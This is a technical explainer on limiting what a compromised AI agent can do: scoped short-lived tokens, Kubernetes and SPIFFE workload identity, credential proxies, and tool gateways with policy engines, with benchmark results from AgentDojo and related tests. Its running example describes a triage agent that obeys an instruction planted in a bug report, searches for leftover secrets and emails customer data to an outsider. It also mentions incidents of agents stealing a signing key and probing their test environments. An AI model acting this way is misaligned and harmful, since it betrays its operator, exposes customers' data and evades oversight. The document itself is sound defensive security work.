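When an agent's request reaches an allowed service, its credential determines what the agent can do there. The triage agent's token gives it access to 200 repositories, although the task needs only one. A list of allowed servers can't restrict the agent to that one, because all 200 are at the same address. The company can reduce the possible damage by issuing a token that grants less access and expires sooner. It can also keep the token outside the agent's pod, so that the agent can use the access but can't copy the token.

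### Limits a credential can carry

A credential can carry five kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it restricts | The triage agent's token | A token that fits the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the holder may do | Read and write | Read, and write to a branch for proposed fixes |
| Resource | What the holder may do it to | 200 repositories | One repository |
| Receiving service | Where the token works | The code host | The code host |
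| Lifetime | How long it works | 90 days | 15 minutes |
| Holder | Who may present it | Anyone with a copy | Only a program that has a matching key |

Many common credentials lack most of these limits. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in *Back to the Future* that a static API key, a fixed password for a program, gives broad access to a service and works for anyone who obtains it. A long-lived token may have some limits on what it can access, but it also works for anyone with a copy, so it is called a bearer token.

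Limiting a token to one receiving service, called its audience, prevents that service from reusing the token at another. For example, if an agent sends a log server a token issued for that server, whoever runs the server shouldn't be able to open a database with it. According to Red Hat's reference for Kubernetes tokens, a service should reject any token that doesn't list it as an audience. A token can list several audiences, but each of those services could then use it at the others.

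All of these limits depend on the receiving service checking them. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) describes an attack in which foreign actors stole a cloud vendor's signing key, the secret an issuer uses to sign its tokens. The key should have worked only in the vendor's commercial systems, but faulty checks let government email servers accept tokens signed with it. The attackers stole more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

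### How a pod gets a short-lived token

Short-lived tokens raise a practical problem. A program has to prove its identity every time it asks for a new one, and if it does so with a password, the password becomes the long-lived secret that an attacker wants. A container platform offers a way out because it started the program and can vouch for it. On Kubernetes the process goes as follows:

1. The platform starts the pod on a node, under a service account that the operator has chosen.
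2. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages the pods on a node, asks the API server for a token for the new pod. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, a kubelet may request tokens only for pods on its own node, and each token must be bound to one pod.
3. The API server signs a token that contains the account, the pod, the node, the audience and the expiry time.
4. The kubelet writes the token to a file in the pod and replaces it before it expires.
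5. The program sends the token to an identity service, which checks the signature, the audience and the expiry time, and then looks up what this account may have.
6. The identity service returns an access token for the system that the program needs to use, such as the code host.

The token in the file identifies the program, and the access token grants access to a particular resource. If the code host receives only the access token, a leak there doesn't expose the pod's identity token.

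The operator requests the identity token in the pod's description:

```yaml
volumes:
- name: identity
  projected:
    sources:
    - serviceAccountToken:
        audience: https://identity.example.com
        expirationSeconds: 900
        path: token
```

The `audience` line makes the token valid only at the company's identity service, so the Kubernetes API server will refuse it. The pod can have this token even if the operator has turned off the automatic one with `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. The container also needs a `volumeMounts` entry to access the file. The requested lifetime here is 900 seconds, or 15 minutes. The default is one hour, and Kubernetes refuses requests for less than 10 minutes, according to the guide *Kubernetes service account tokens*. An issuer may return a different lifetime, so a program should read the expiry time in the response.

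Kubernetes has no command for cancelling one of these tokens. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, an operator who no longer trusts a token has to delete its pod. The API server will then refuse the token, but many other services check the signature and expiry time themselves without contacting the cluster, and they will accept the token until it expires. To learn of the deletion, they have to send the token to the API server's TokenReview function. A company that wants to cut off access quickly should therefore have its identity service use TokenReview, and keep token lifetimes short for services that don't.

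### Identity outside the cluster

A cloud provider can act as the identity service. In cloud federation, an administrator configures the provider to accept tokens signed by a particular cluster and links one service account to one role at the provider. The pod presents its Kubernetes token and receives a temporary credential for that role, so nobody has to store a cloud key in the cluster. The link must name the exact namespace and service account, because a link that accepts any account in the cluster lets every pod obtain the role.

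Companies that run programs on several platforms often use SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which gives each program an identity in the same format wherever it runs. SPIRE, the most common implementation, runs a process on each machine. When a program requests an identity, this process identifies the program's pod, checks the pod's account and namespace against a list that administrators keep, and returns a short-lived certificate or token. Two programs with these certificates can authenticate each other over an encrypted connection without sharing a password.

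*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, reports that the secrets store HashiCorp Vault has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21. An agent can therefore use its identity to fetch a secret, without a separate password for the store. The payments company Block runs SPIFFE together with OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, and WIMSE, a newer effort to carry workload identity between systems. Block's deployment shows that a large company can operate these systems, but not how much they limit a compromised agent.

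Separate identities also make it possible to distinguish agents in a service's logs, unlike the shared credential at OpenAI's package service. But the platform confirms only the pod's identity. An agent that follows a planted instruction still runs in the same pod under the same account, so the identity service will give it the same access tokens. The identity service's rules therefore limit what a compromised agent can obtain. If they let the triage agent's account request a token for any repository, the 15-minute limit achieves little, because the agent can request 200 tokens.

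### Acting for a user

The triage agent serves the whole company, but many agents act for whoever is using them. An agent that answers questions about company files shouldn't show an intern the salary list just because the agent's own account can read it. NVIDIA's red team found several agents that held one employee's credentials but accepted instructions from anyone on the internal network. NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the person using it.

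Some users solve this by giving the agent their own password or token. NIST says this has quickly become common and warns against it, since the receiving service can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. OAuth has a better method called token exchange. The user signs in and receives a token. The agent runtime sends this token to an authorisation server together with a token that proves the agent's own identity. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this user, then returns a new token. The new token identifies the user and can also identify the agent acting for them. The runtime can request fewer rights than the user has, such as read access to one folder, and a token that works at only one service.

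When one agent passes work to another, the second agent's runtime can repeat the exchange to request a token with even narrower rights. The authorisation server must refuse any request that would widen the rights, or the chain of exchanges offers no protection.

Token exchange needs a user whose authority the agent can borrow, and the operator must be careful about who counts as one. In the triage example, the outsider who submitted the bug report supplied text for the agent to read but is not its user, so the agent should use its own account with narrow permissions. If an employee asks the agent to look into the report, the exchange gives the agent some of that employee's rights, and the planted instruction can then cause the agent to misuse them. *AI Identity* calls this the confused-deputy problem. OAuth confirms that a token is valid and has the right scope, but an attacker can still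 mislead a properly authenticated agent into using the token on the wrong target.

### Tokens tied to a key

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, and tying the token to a key can make it useless to anyone without that key. OAuth can do this with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The program creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each later request, the program sends the token and a short statement containing the request's method, address and time, signed with the private key. The service checks that the signature comes from the key identified in the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it because they don't have the private key needed to sign the statement.

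Kubernetes offers a weaker check of the same kind. Its tokens contain the identity of the pod's node. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, a service that has another way to identify the calling machine can compare the two identities and refuse a token copied to a different node. The API server doesn't make this comparison, and the check can't detect misuse by another program on the same node.

Key binding protects well against leaks from logs and other services but less well against the agent. If the private key is a file in the sandbox, a compromised agent can copy it along with the token. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design similar to passkeys, which keeps the key in hardware and lets trusted software, rather than the agent, determine which service the login is for. The design also includes permissions signed by a person and approval of individual actions. An agent couldn't copy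 the key out of such hardware, but it could still ask for signatures on requests that its permissions allow.

### What NIST recommends so far

NIST says that organisations can already use dynamic tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience, and that agents need their own identities and credentials. It describes the individual standards with varying degrees of confidence:

| Standard | Purpose | NIST's description in August 2026 |
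|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access through tokens | Available now as a starting point |
| SPIFFE | Identities for programs | Available now as a starting point |
| DPoP | Tokens tied to a key | Can reduce many kinds of token theft |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Requests for a specific action on a specific resource | A response to broad, fixed scopes |
| WIMSE | Program identity across several systems | Emerging |
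| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Using a company login to get access to another application | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Passing narrowed rights along a chain of calls | Still working out methods |

NIST has not turned this list into a specification for agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, named the standards that NIST was considering for a demonstration project, including OAuth and SPIFFE. They also asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a practice guide with a working example, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments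 in November. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.)

Internet standards for agents are also unfinished. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the subject came up repeatedly at the latest Internet Engineering Task Force meeting, in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a separate session on delegation. Research is also thin, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers for its category on identity and delegated credentials. An operator can safely adopt the established parts now, but should expect the parts designed specifically for agents to change.

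NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. The draft particularly emphasised signing keys, the kind of key that OpenAI's agents stole in July. An operator who moves to short-lived tokens should therefore keep the signing key in dedicated hardware or a separate signing service that no agent can reach.

### Calculating exposure

A simple measure shows how much a narrower token could help the triage company. Multiply the number of repositories a token opens by the number of days it remains valid:

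exposure = repositories × days

The current token gives 200 × 90 = 18,000 repository-days. A token for one repository that lasts 15 minutes, or 1/96 of a day, gives about 0.01. The company can also change only one of the two limits:

| Repositories | Lifetime | Repository-days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 days | 18,000 |
| 1 | 90 days | 90 |
| 200 | 15 minutes | 2.1 |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 0.01 |

Shortening the token's lifetime and limiting the number of repositories it can reach together reduce the exposure by a factor of about 1.7 million. The shorter lifetime contributes a factor of 8,640, and the smaller number of repositories contributes a factor of 200. The lifetime matters most when someone tries a stolen token weeks later, but the number of repositories matters more when the agent is already compromised. If all 200 repositories total 8 GB, the agent would need about 9 MB per second to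 copy everything within 15 minutes, which an ordinary data centre connection can carry.

The measure also leaves out renewal. An agent that can get a new token every 15 minutes has continuous access for as long as its pod runs. Over 90 days, its access to one repository would total 90 repository-days, but each token it could leak would still count for only 0.01.

The measure also omits how sensitive each repository is and what the holder may do there. Fifteen minutes of write access to the repository that controls production could do more harm than 90 days of read access to 199 sets of old documentation. The harm can also outlast the token, since expiry doesn't retrieve copied code or undo a harmful change. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for research computing services, says that lifetimes should depend on how well a token is protected, what harm its loss would cause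 and what other safeguards exist. The triage company could start by ranking its repositories by sensitivity and removing access to the most sensitive ones from every agent's token.

With very short token lifetimes, an identity service outage stops every agent that depends on the service within minutes. A token can also expire in the middle of a long job, so the runtime has to renew it. Some code hosts may not issue tokens with lifetimes as short as 15 minutes. A one-hour token for one repository would give about 0.04 repository-days, which is still a very large improvement.

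### Why environment variables expose secrets

Operators commonly give a program its secrets as environment variables, named values that the platform sets when the program starts. Any programs it launches normally inherit them. This is better than writing passwords into code, and NVIDIA considers it reasonable when only the operator's own code runs in the container. But an agent runs commands that the model chooses and software that strangers wrote, and any of these can read the variables. Putting the secret in a file doesn't help if the agent's commands run under an account that can read the file.

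Secrets also spread beyond where the operator put them. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in code repositories, configuration files, command histories and the places where command-line tools save logins. Some were refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, so a short access-token lifetime gives little protection once a refresh token leaks. The audit in *Caging the Agents* found credentials in shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that every user on the machine could read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that agent software still lacks standard practices for handling secrets.

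NVIDIA's testers showed that telling a model to keep a secret is unreliable. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes the underlying problem that an agent holding a bearer credential can both use it and reveal it. To let the agent use a credential without being able to reveal it, the operator has to keep the credential somewhere the agent can't read.

### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that adds the real secret to an approved request. The agent has only a placeholder, such as the text `REPO_TOKEN`, where its tools expect a token. Suppose the triage agent wants to read a file from the code host:

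1. The agent's tool prepares an ordinary request with the placeholder in the login header and sends it to the proxy.
2. The proxy establishes which pod sent the request, for example from the pod's identity token.
3. It checks whether that pod may use this secret at this destination, and may also check the method and path.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request over its own encrypted connection.
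5. The code host answers, and the proxy passes the answer to the agent.

The proxy must check the destination before it adds the secret. Otherwise an agent could send a request to an outsider's server, and the proxy would include the real token. The proxy should also replace the placeholder only in the login header. If it replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request, an agent could write `REPO_TOKEN` in a public comment on the code host, and the proxy would publish the real token.

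NVIDIA's OpenShell keeps real keys away from the agent. Jessica Forrester, chief architect of Red Hat AI, says that a key "gets masked on the way in and then swapped on the way out" (quoted in Stevens, 2026, *AI agent security sees Red Hat layer masked keys and sandboxes*). Someone who tricks the agent into revealing its keys therefore doesn't get the real ones. Forrester says that Red Hat had previously given its software development agents only data fetched in advance, and that OpenShell allowed it to loosen that restriction.

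Operators have to make sure that agents can't bypass the proxy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that authorises tool calls, uses three safeguards. A program checks the agent's configuration for tools that bypass the gateway. A network rule allows outbound traffic only through the gateway. The gateway also holds all the secrets and adds them to a call after authorising it. The paper ranks this last safeguard as the strongest because a tool that bypasses the gateway reaches its destination without a credential.

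The proxy's location affects how well it is protected. In *Caging the Agents*, it runs as a second container in the agent's pod and holds the keys for the model service, the code host and other services. A proxy that serves one pod needs only that pod's secrets. But the two containers share a kernel. Kubernetes network policies also can't tell them apart, so the agent's container can connect directly to every service that the proxy may contact. It would have no company credential, but it could use an outsider's key, as in the Claude Cowork case. A proxy in a separate pod avoids both problems, but it usually serves many agents and has to identify each one reliably.

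Web requests suit this method because the login is a piece of text that the proxy can replace. Many databases and remote login systems use a longer exchange in which the secret never appears as plain text, so the proxy has to log in itself and pass the agent's queries through that connection. Jin and colleagues' prototype does something similar for SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. A local broker holds the key and runs only permitted actions. They present a plan for testing it against prompt injection but no results yet, so the argument for this design is based only on how it works.

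### What a credential proxy can't prevent

The agent can still use every permission behind the proxy. In *Caging the Agents*, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy's interface but can't read the credentials. The attacker can send requests from the agent's pod for as long as the pod runs, and the proxy will add the credentials to each request that meets its rules. The paper's proxy limits the number and size of the agent's requests, which slows the copying of data but doesn't prevent it. The operator also needs narrow credentials behind the proxy and, for dangerous actions, checks on the arguments of each call.

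An attacker who takes over the proxy may get the secrets of dozens of agents at once. The proxy should therefore run no agent-supplied code, accept connections only from the pods it serves, and block those pods from its administration page. It can also avoid storing most secrets by using workload identity to fetch short-lived tokens when it needs them. An attacker would then find fewer long-lived secrets, but could still request new tokens until the operator disables the proxy's identity. The proxy also shouldn't log complete requests, because they contain the secrets it adds.

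A service can also send the secret back. Some diagnostic pages repeat a request's headers, and some error messages include the login that failed. If the agent contacts such a page through the proxy, the response will contain the real token. The proxy can search each response for the secret and remove it, but it may miss the secret if the service has encoded or split it. It is safer for the proxy to add secrets only to requests for the paths that the task needs. The same rule should exclude pages that create new tokens, since the agent could otherwise request a new token from the code host and read it in the response.

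### The triage agent with narrower credentials

Even if the triage company keeps the sandbox and network rules from the earlier sections, an agent that has the original token and follows the planted instruction at 10:00 can read all 200 repositories and email the token to the outsider.

Now suppose the company issues 15-minute tokens for the one repository and switches to a database account that can read only customers' names, email addresses and product versions. At 10:02 the agent tries to open the other 199 repositories, and the code host refuses each request. A database query for payment details also fails. These refusals are a clear warning because the agent's normal work produces almost none. At Hugging Face, Kubernetes similarly refused an agent's requests when the node credential the agent had obtained was too narrow.

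The agent may respond to the refusals by looking for other secrets. It searches its environment variables, its files and the history of the repository, where it finds a token that an engineer saved by mistake two years ago. The token still works and opens 60 repositories. NIST warns that agents may find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. This old token undoes much of the benefit of the company's narrow one. The company should search its repositories for secrets and revoke any it finds, because a secret stays in the history after its file is deleted.

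The company could instead put the 15-minute token behind a credential proxy that reads the agent's requests to the code host. The proxy removes any login the agent supplies and adds only the approved token. When the agent tries the engineer's old token, the proxy discards it, and the code host refuses the request because it falls outside the approved token's narrow scope. The proxy also records that the agent supplied an unknown credential, which should never happen in normal work. The company still has to revoke the old token, because an outsider could use it from elsewhere if the agent emailed it.

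| | Original token | Narrow token | Narrow token behind a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories the assigned token opens | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| What an outsider gets if the agent emails its assigned token | 200 repositories for up to 90 days | 1 repository for up to 15 minutes | A useless placeholder |
| What the agent can do with the engineer's old token | Open 60 repositories | Open 60 repositories | Nothing at the code host |
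| First sign of trouble | None at the code host | Refused requests | Refused requests and an unknown credential |

When the employee notices the attack at 10:40 and deletes the pod, a token that the agent obtained and emailed just before then could still work until 10:55. With the proxy, there is no copied repository token that has to expire, but the company also has to block the agent's account at the proxy so that a replacement pod doesn't regain the same access.

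Under either arrangement, the agent can still write a harmful change to the branch for proposed fixes. It can also read the names and email addresses of all 50,000 customers, because a bug might affect any of them, and email the list to the outsider from the company's account.

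## Checking each tool call against a policy

Even with a narrow credential that it never sees, the triage agent can email the customer list to an outsider. The mail service delivers the message because the request is authenticated and comes from the company's account. The service has no information about the agent's task, which was to warn customers about a bug. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, point out that several recent attacks of this kind exploited no software flaw and used only permissions that the agent legitimately held.

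To catch such a request, the company has to check it at a point where both the task and the details of the request are known. It can route the agent's tool calls through a service called a tool gateway and use a policy engine, a program outside the model, to allow or refuse each call by fixed rules.

### One call through the gateway

Suppose the triage agent has found the cause of a bug and wants to warn a customer:

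1. The model proposes a call to the tool `send_email`, with an address and a text as arguments. The agent runtime passes the proposal to the gateway.
2. The gateway identifies the pod from its identity token and looks up which bug report the pod is working on. It takes the report's number from the company's queue, because a compromised agent could supply a false one.
3. It checks that the arguments have the form the tool expects, such as a single valid email address.
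4. The policy engine compares the tool, the arguments and the number of earlier calls with its rules.
5. If the engine allows the call, the gateway adds the mail credential, sends the email with exactly the arguments that the engine checked, and returns the result.
6. If the engine refuses, nothing reaches the mail service. The gateway returns an error with the reason, and the model can try something else.

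*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a strict order for the fourth step. The engine looks first for a rule that forbids the call, then for one that allows it, and refuses any call that matches neither. A prohibition therefore always overrides a rule that allows the call, whereas Kubernetes permissions cannot express prohibitions. Progent can respond to a refusal by stopping the agent or asking the user. By default, it tells the agent to continue with the original task, so one refused call doesn't end legitimate work.

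### A policy for the triage agent

Every policy engine has its own notation. In a simplified one, the triage company's policy could look like this:

```yaml
agent: triage
count_per: bug_report
default: refuse
allow:
- tool: read_file
  repository: app
- tool: run_code
- tool: propose_fix
  repository: app
  branch: triage/*
  max_calls: 1
- tool: query_customers
  columns: [name, email, version]
  max_rows: 200
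  max_calls: 2
- tool: send_email
  to: one address that query_customers returned for this report
  max_characters: 2000
  attachments: none
  max_calls: 400
```

The engine blocks any tool that isn't listed in the policy. For each bug report, the agent can read the records of at most 400 of the 50,000 customers, and it can email only the addresses in those records. If a planted instruction tells the agent to send an email, the email fails unless it is addressed to one of those customers.

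The counts reset with each report, so someone who files many reports gets a new allowance each time. Reading the whole table would take at least 125 reports, and a daily limit would stop that too. The limits also hinder legitimate work. When a bug affects 5,000 customers, an employee has to raise the limit for that report. *aiAuthZ* measured a similar problem in a banking test, where a strict allowlist blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

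Rules like these work best on tools that do one thing. `query_customers` accepts a product version and a list of columns and writes the database query itself. If it accepted free-form queries, the engine would have to work out what each query does before it could apply a limit. A narrow tool also helps with the agent that restarts Deployments. That agent needs patch permission, which Kubernetes can't limit to restarts. If the gateway offers a `restart` tool that takes only the Deployment's name and makes the edit itself, the agent's own account no longer needs that permission.

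`run_code` is the exception because a script can do almost anything and the engine checks only the call that starts it. The company can allow these calls freely because the scripts run in a separate pod that has no credentials and very little network access.

### Where the rules have to be

Pirch and colleagues examined four agents and found that all of them check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. The researchers treat this as a failure to separate privileges, because an attacker who takes over the part that reads hostile text also controls the check.

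The gateway, its rules and its counters therefore belong in their own pod. The agent's service account must not be able to edit the gateway's settings or create pods that run under the gateway's account. The egress policy has to block direct connections from the agent to the database and the mail service, or the agent could bypass the gateway. The rules also can't be in the repository where the triage agent proposes fixes, unless an employee reviews every change before it takes effect.

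An operator can install Progent as a library inside the agent's program or as a separate proxy. The library checks every tool, including built-in ones, but malicious code that takes over the program could remove the check. The agent can't tamper with the proxy, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent, so an operator who uses it should turn those tools off or confine them in the sandbox.

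### What the Model Context Protocol enforces

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to other systems. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) gives 28 July 2026 as the date of the latest version.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets the format in which a program lists and calls tools, but leaves the decision about each call to others. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but doesn't mandate a particular way of asking. Its general principles are stricter and require the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. However, the specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", as did the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision. According to the Agentic AI Foundation,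 the July version also refines how MCP works with OAuth, which helps establish who may call a tool server but not whether a particular call suits the task.

Tools can carry labels that mark them, for example, as read-only or destructive. In March, the Model Context Protocol maintainers stressed that these labels are hints. The operator of a malicious tool server can label a tool read-only and still have it delete files. For restrictions that must be guaranteed, the maintainers recommend fixed controls such as sandboxes and network rules.

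The July version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions, which complicates call limits. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to link several calls now uses an identifier passed as an ordinary tool argument. If a gateway counted calls by that identifier, a compromised agent might reset its count by changing it. Counting by the number from the company's queue avoids this problem.

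The maintainers also argue that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. They cite Willison's warning about agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can use such an agent to steal data by planting an instruction in the content it reads. The triage agent has all three capabilities, through the customer database, the bug reports and the mail account.

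### Four ways to set the rules

The triage policy can stay the same for months because the agent's job doesn't change. A general assistant gets a new job with every request, so Progent has a language model write a policy for each task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the engine blocks the attempt.

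The model that updates the policy reads the same hostile email and might add the permission. Progent therefore passes each new policy to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows no new calls. Any policy that does allow new calls needs approval, as 6% of updates did in Shi and colleagues' tests. The guarantee holds only if the original request comes from someone trustworthy, so the triage company couldn't let a model derive a policy from an outsider's bug report.

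*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) adds rules to an agent that is otherwise free to act. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a money transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, requires the user's confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, substitute a different action or make the model reconsider. A call that triggers no rule goes ahead, so a forgotten rule can let a harmful call through, whereas in Progent it blocks useful work.

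AgentSpec's rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs and every hazardous task given to a simulated household robot. The robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took about 3 milliseconds, while the code agent's runs averaged 25 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so unfamiliar dangers would probably be harder to catch. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of the risky code. Some of these rules protected only the files named in the examples, and one for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

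In CaMeL, another 2025 design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A separate model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks each value's origin and checks it before every call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that an ordinary permission check isn't enough, because if an agent is allowed to send email, a planted instruction can put secrets into a plausible message and the check will pass it.

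CaMeL sets the program before the agent reads anything untrusted, so a planted instruction can't add a step, but the agent also can't change its plan when it discovers something useful. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a newer data-tracking system that keeps the ordinary agent loop and completes roughly as many tasks as CaMeL.

A permission can also last longer than the agent needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is adding a timeout setting to one file and briefly needs to edit a second. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to the second file on request if the operator's rules for the task provide for it, and withdraws the access once the tests pass. Only events outside the model's control, such as a test that PORTICO ran, can end or renew a permission, so the model's claim that a step is finished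 has no effect.

In ten runs, an agent tried to read the file again after the permission had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while an otherwise identical system that didn't withdraw permissions allowed all ten. This confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions. Tighter control also meant that agents completed fewer coding runs, 161 of 185 under PORTICO compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. Most of these tests used a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. In a check of newer models on three tasks under PORTICO, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed all three, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one.

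Revoking a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the triage company revoked the permission to query customers when the emails began, the earlier query results would still be in the agent's context.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Hempel and colleagues published the newest side-by-side figures for two of these designs in October 2026. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with instructions planted in the tools' output. Kairos is their own system, which adds a reviewing model to fixed rules.

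| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3.6-35B | Ordinary tasks completed, Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.3% | 84.6% |

Across studies, CaMeL consistently stops nearly all attacks but completes well under half of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that no attack on CaMeL succeeded and that it completed 29.9% of tasks.

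Progent's results vary widely between studies. Shi and colleagues measured 1.0% attack success with GPT-4o, even though their test approved every wider policy automatically. *SecureClaw* measured 3.8% attack success, with 60.8% of ordinary tasks completed. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), which used hand-written policies, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. The studies used different models and settings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the quality of the policy seems to matter a lot. Hand-written rules are a good fit for an agent with one fixed job, like the triage agent.

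Strict rules work less well on open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, agents completed 6.7% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 53.3% with no defence.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are also becoming too easy to resist. In *aiAuthZ*'s banking test, two 2026 models resisted all 20 attacks without any defence. But *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites its planted instructions to suit the target, and 8.2% of them succeeded against the recent model DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a filter that had stopped every standard attack. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, Hempel and colleagues found that 52.4% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded without a defence, 7.7% with Progent and 8.8% with Kairos. A good policy engine should stop most attacks by a determined outsider, but not all.

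### Asking a person

Progent and AgentSpec can both refer a tool call to a person when their rules don't settle it. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a person reviewing the first policy and every later expansion, and attack success fell to 0%. They assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow transfers to unrestricted recipients.

People review less carefully when they are busy. The MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. Neither source measured how attention declines as the number of prompts grows, but a rough calculation shows how much time the prompts could take. If the triage agent asked about each of 400 emails and an employee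 spent ten seconds on each, answering the prompts for a single bug report would take more than an hour.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that confirmation prompts in several widely used agents did not let users distinguish a harmful action from a normal one. The gateway should therefore write the prompt from the call's actual arguments, leave out the agent's own explanation, and apply the approval to those arguments only. It should also request approval rarely. For example, an employee at the triage company could approve the text of a bug notice and the number of recipients once, and the gateway would then send it to each customer without asking again.

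### Review by a second model

A second model can review far more calls than a person can. Codex has such a reviewer, called auto-review, but OpenAI left it out of the test that led to the July intrusion. OpenAI later compared that test with Codex's standard setup, but the comparison doesn't show how much auto-review contributes, because the standard setup includes other safeguards.

After its own incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations, which sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic gave no error rates when it announced the classifier.

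A fixed rule gives the same result for the same call every time, and the operator can read it in advance. A reviewing model can assess things a fixed rule can't, such as whether the text of an email is appropriate, but its results may vary. It also often has to read untrusted material, which gives an attacker the chance to manipulate its decision.

*CT0* (2026), a paper about models for cybersecurity work, compared reviewing models with a fixed filter that searched for text patterns, using 64 AgentDojo attack runs. Without a guard, 16 attacks succeeded. With the stronger of two reviewing models, 2 succeeded, and the agent completed 22 of 32 ordinary tasks, one fewer than without a guard. The pattern filter stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 18 of its 64 tasks under attack, down from 42 without a guard. The test used only two fixed kinds of attack, which makes the filter look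 better than it would against an attacker who changes the wording.

Kairos combines both methods. Its fixed rules allow an action at once if the values in it come from trusted sources, and a model judges the remaining actions against the user's task. The model can't override a rule that refuses an action. Until the model decides, Kairos holds the action back and, where possible, lets the agent continue with a private copy of its files or a stand-in reply. In the AgentDojo tests, which simulated the tools, the rules alone settled 83% of actions in ordinary runs. When Kairos refused all other actions, agents completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. When the model judged those actions instead, agents completed 85.1%, and Hempel and colleagues measured no loss of security.

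The adaptive attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. The reviewer mistook those instructions for the user's own. *AutoDojo* found a similar pattern in undefended agents doing banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user fully specified the task and in 66.7% when the user left the action open. For the triage agent, the company should tell the reviewer that a bug report can describe a fault but can't authorise anything.

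### The triage agent behind the gateway

Suppose the company installs the gateway with the policy above. The gateway now holds the credentials for the database, the code host and the mail service, and the agent can reach them only through the gateway.

At 10:00 the agent opens the outsider's bug report and follows the planted instruction. It requests all 50,000 customer records, and the engine blocks the request because the limit is 200 rows. The agent then tries to email the outside address, and the engine blocks the email because no query has returned that address. An alert on such blocked calls would reach the company by 10:05.

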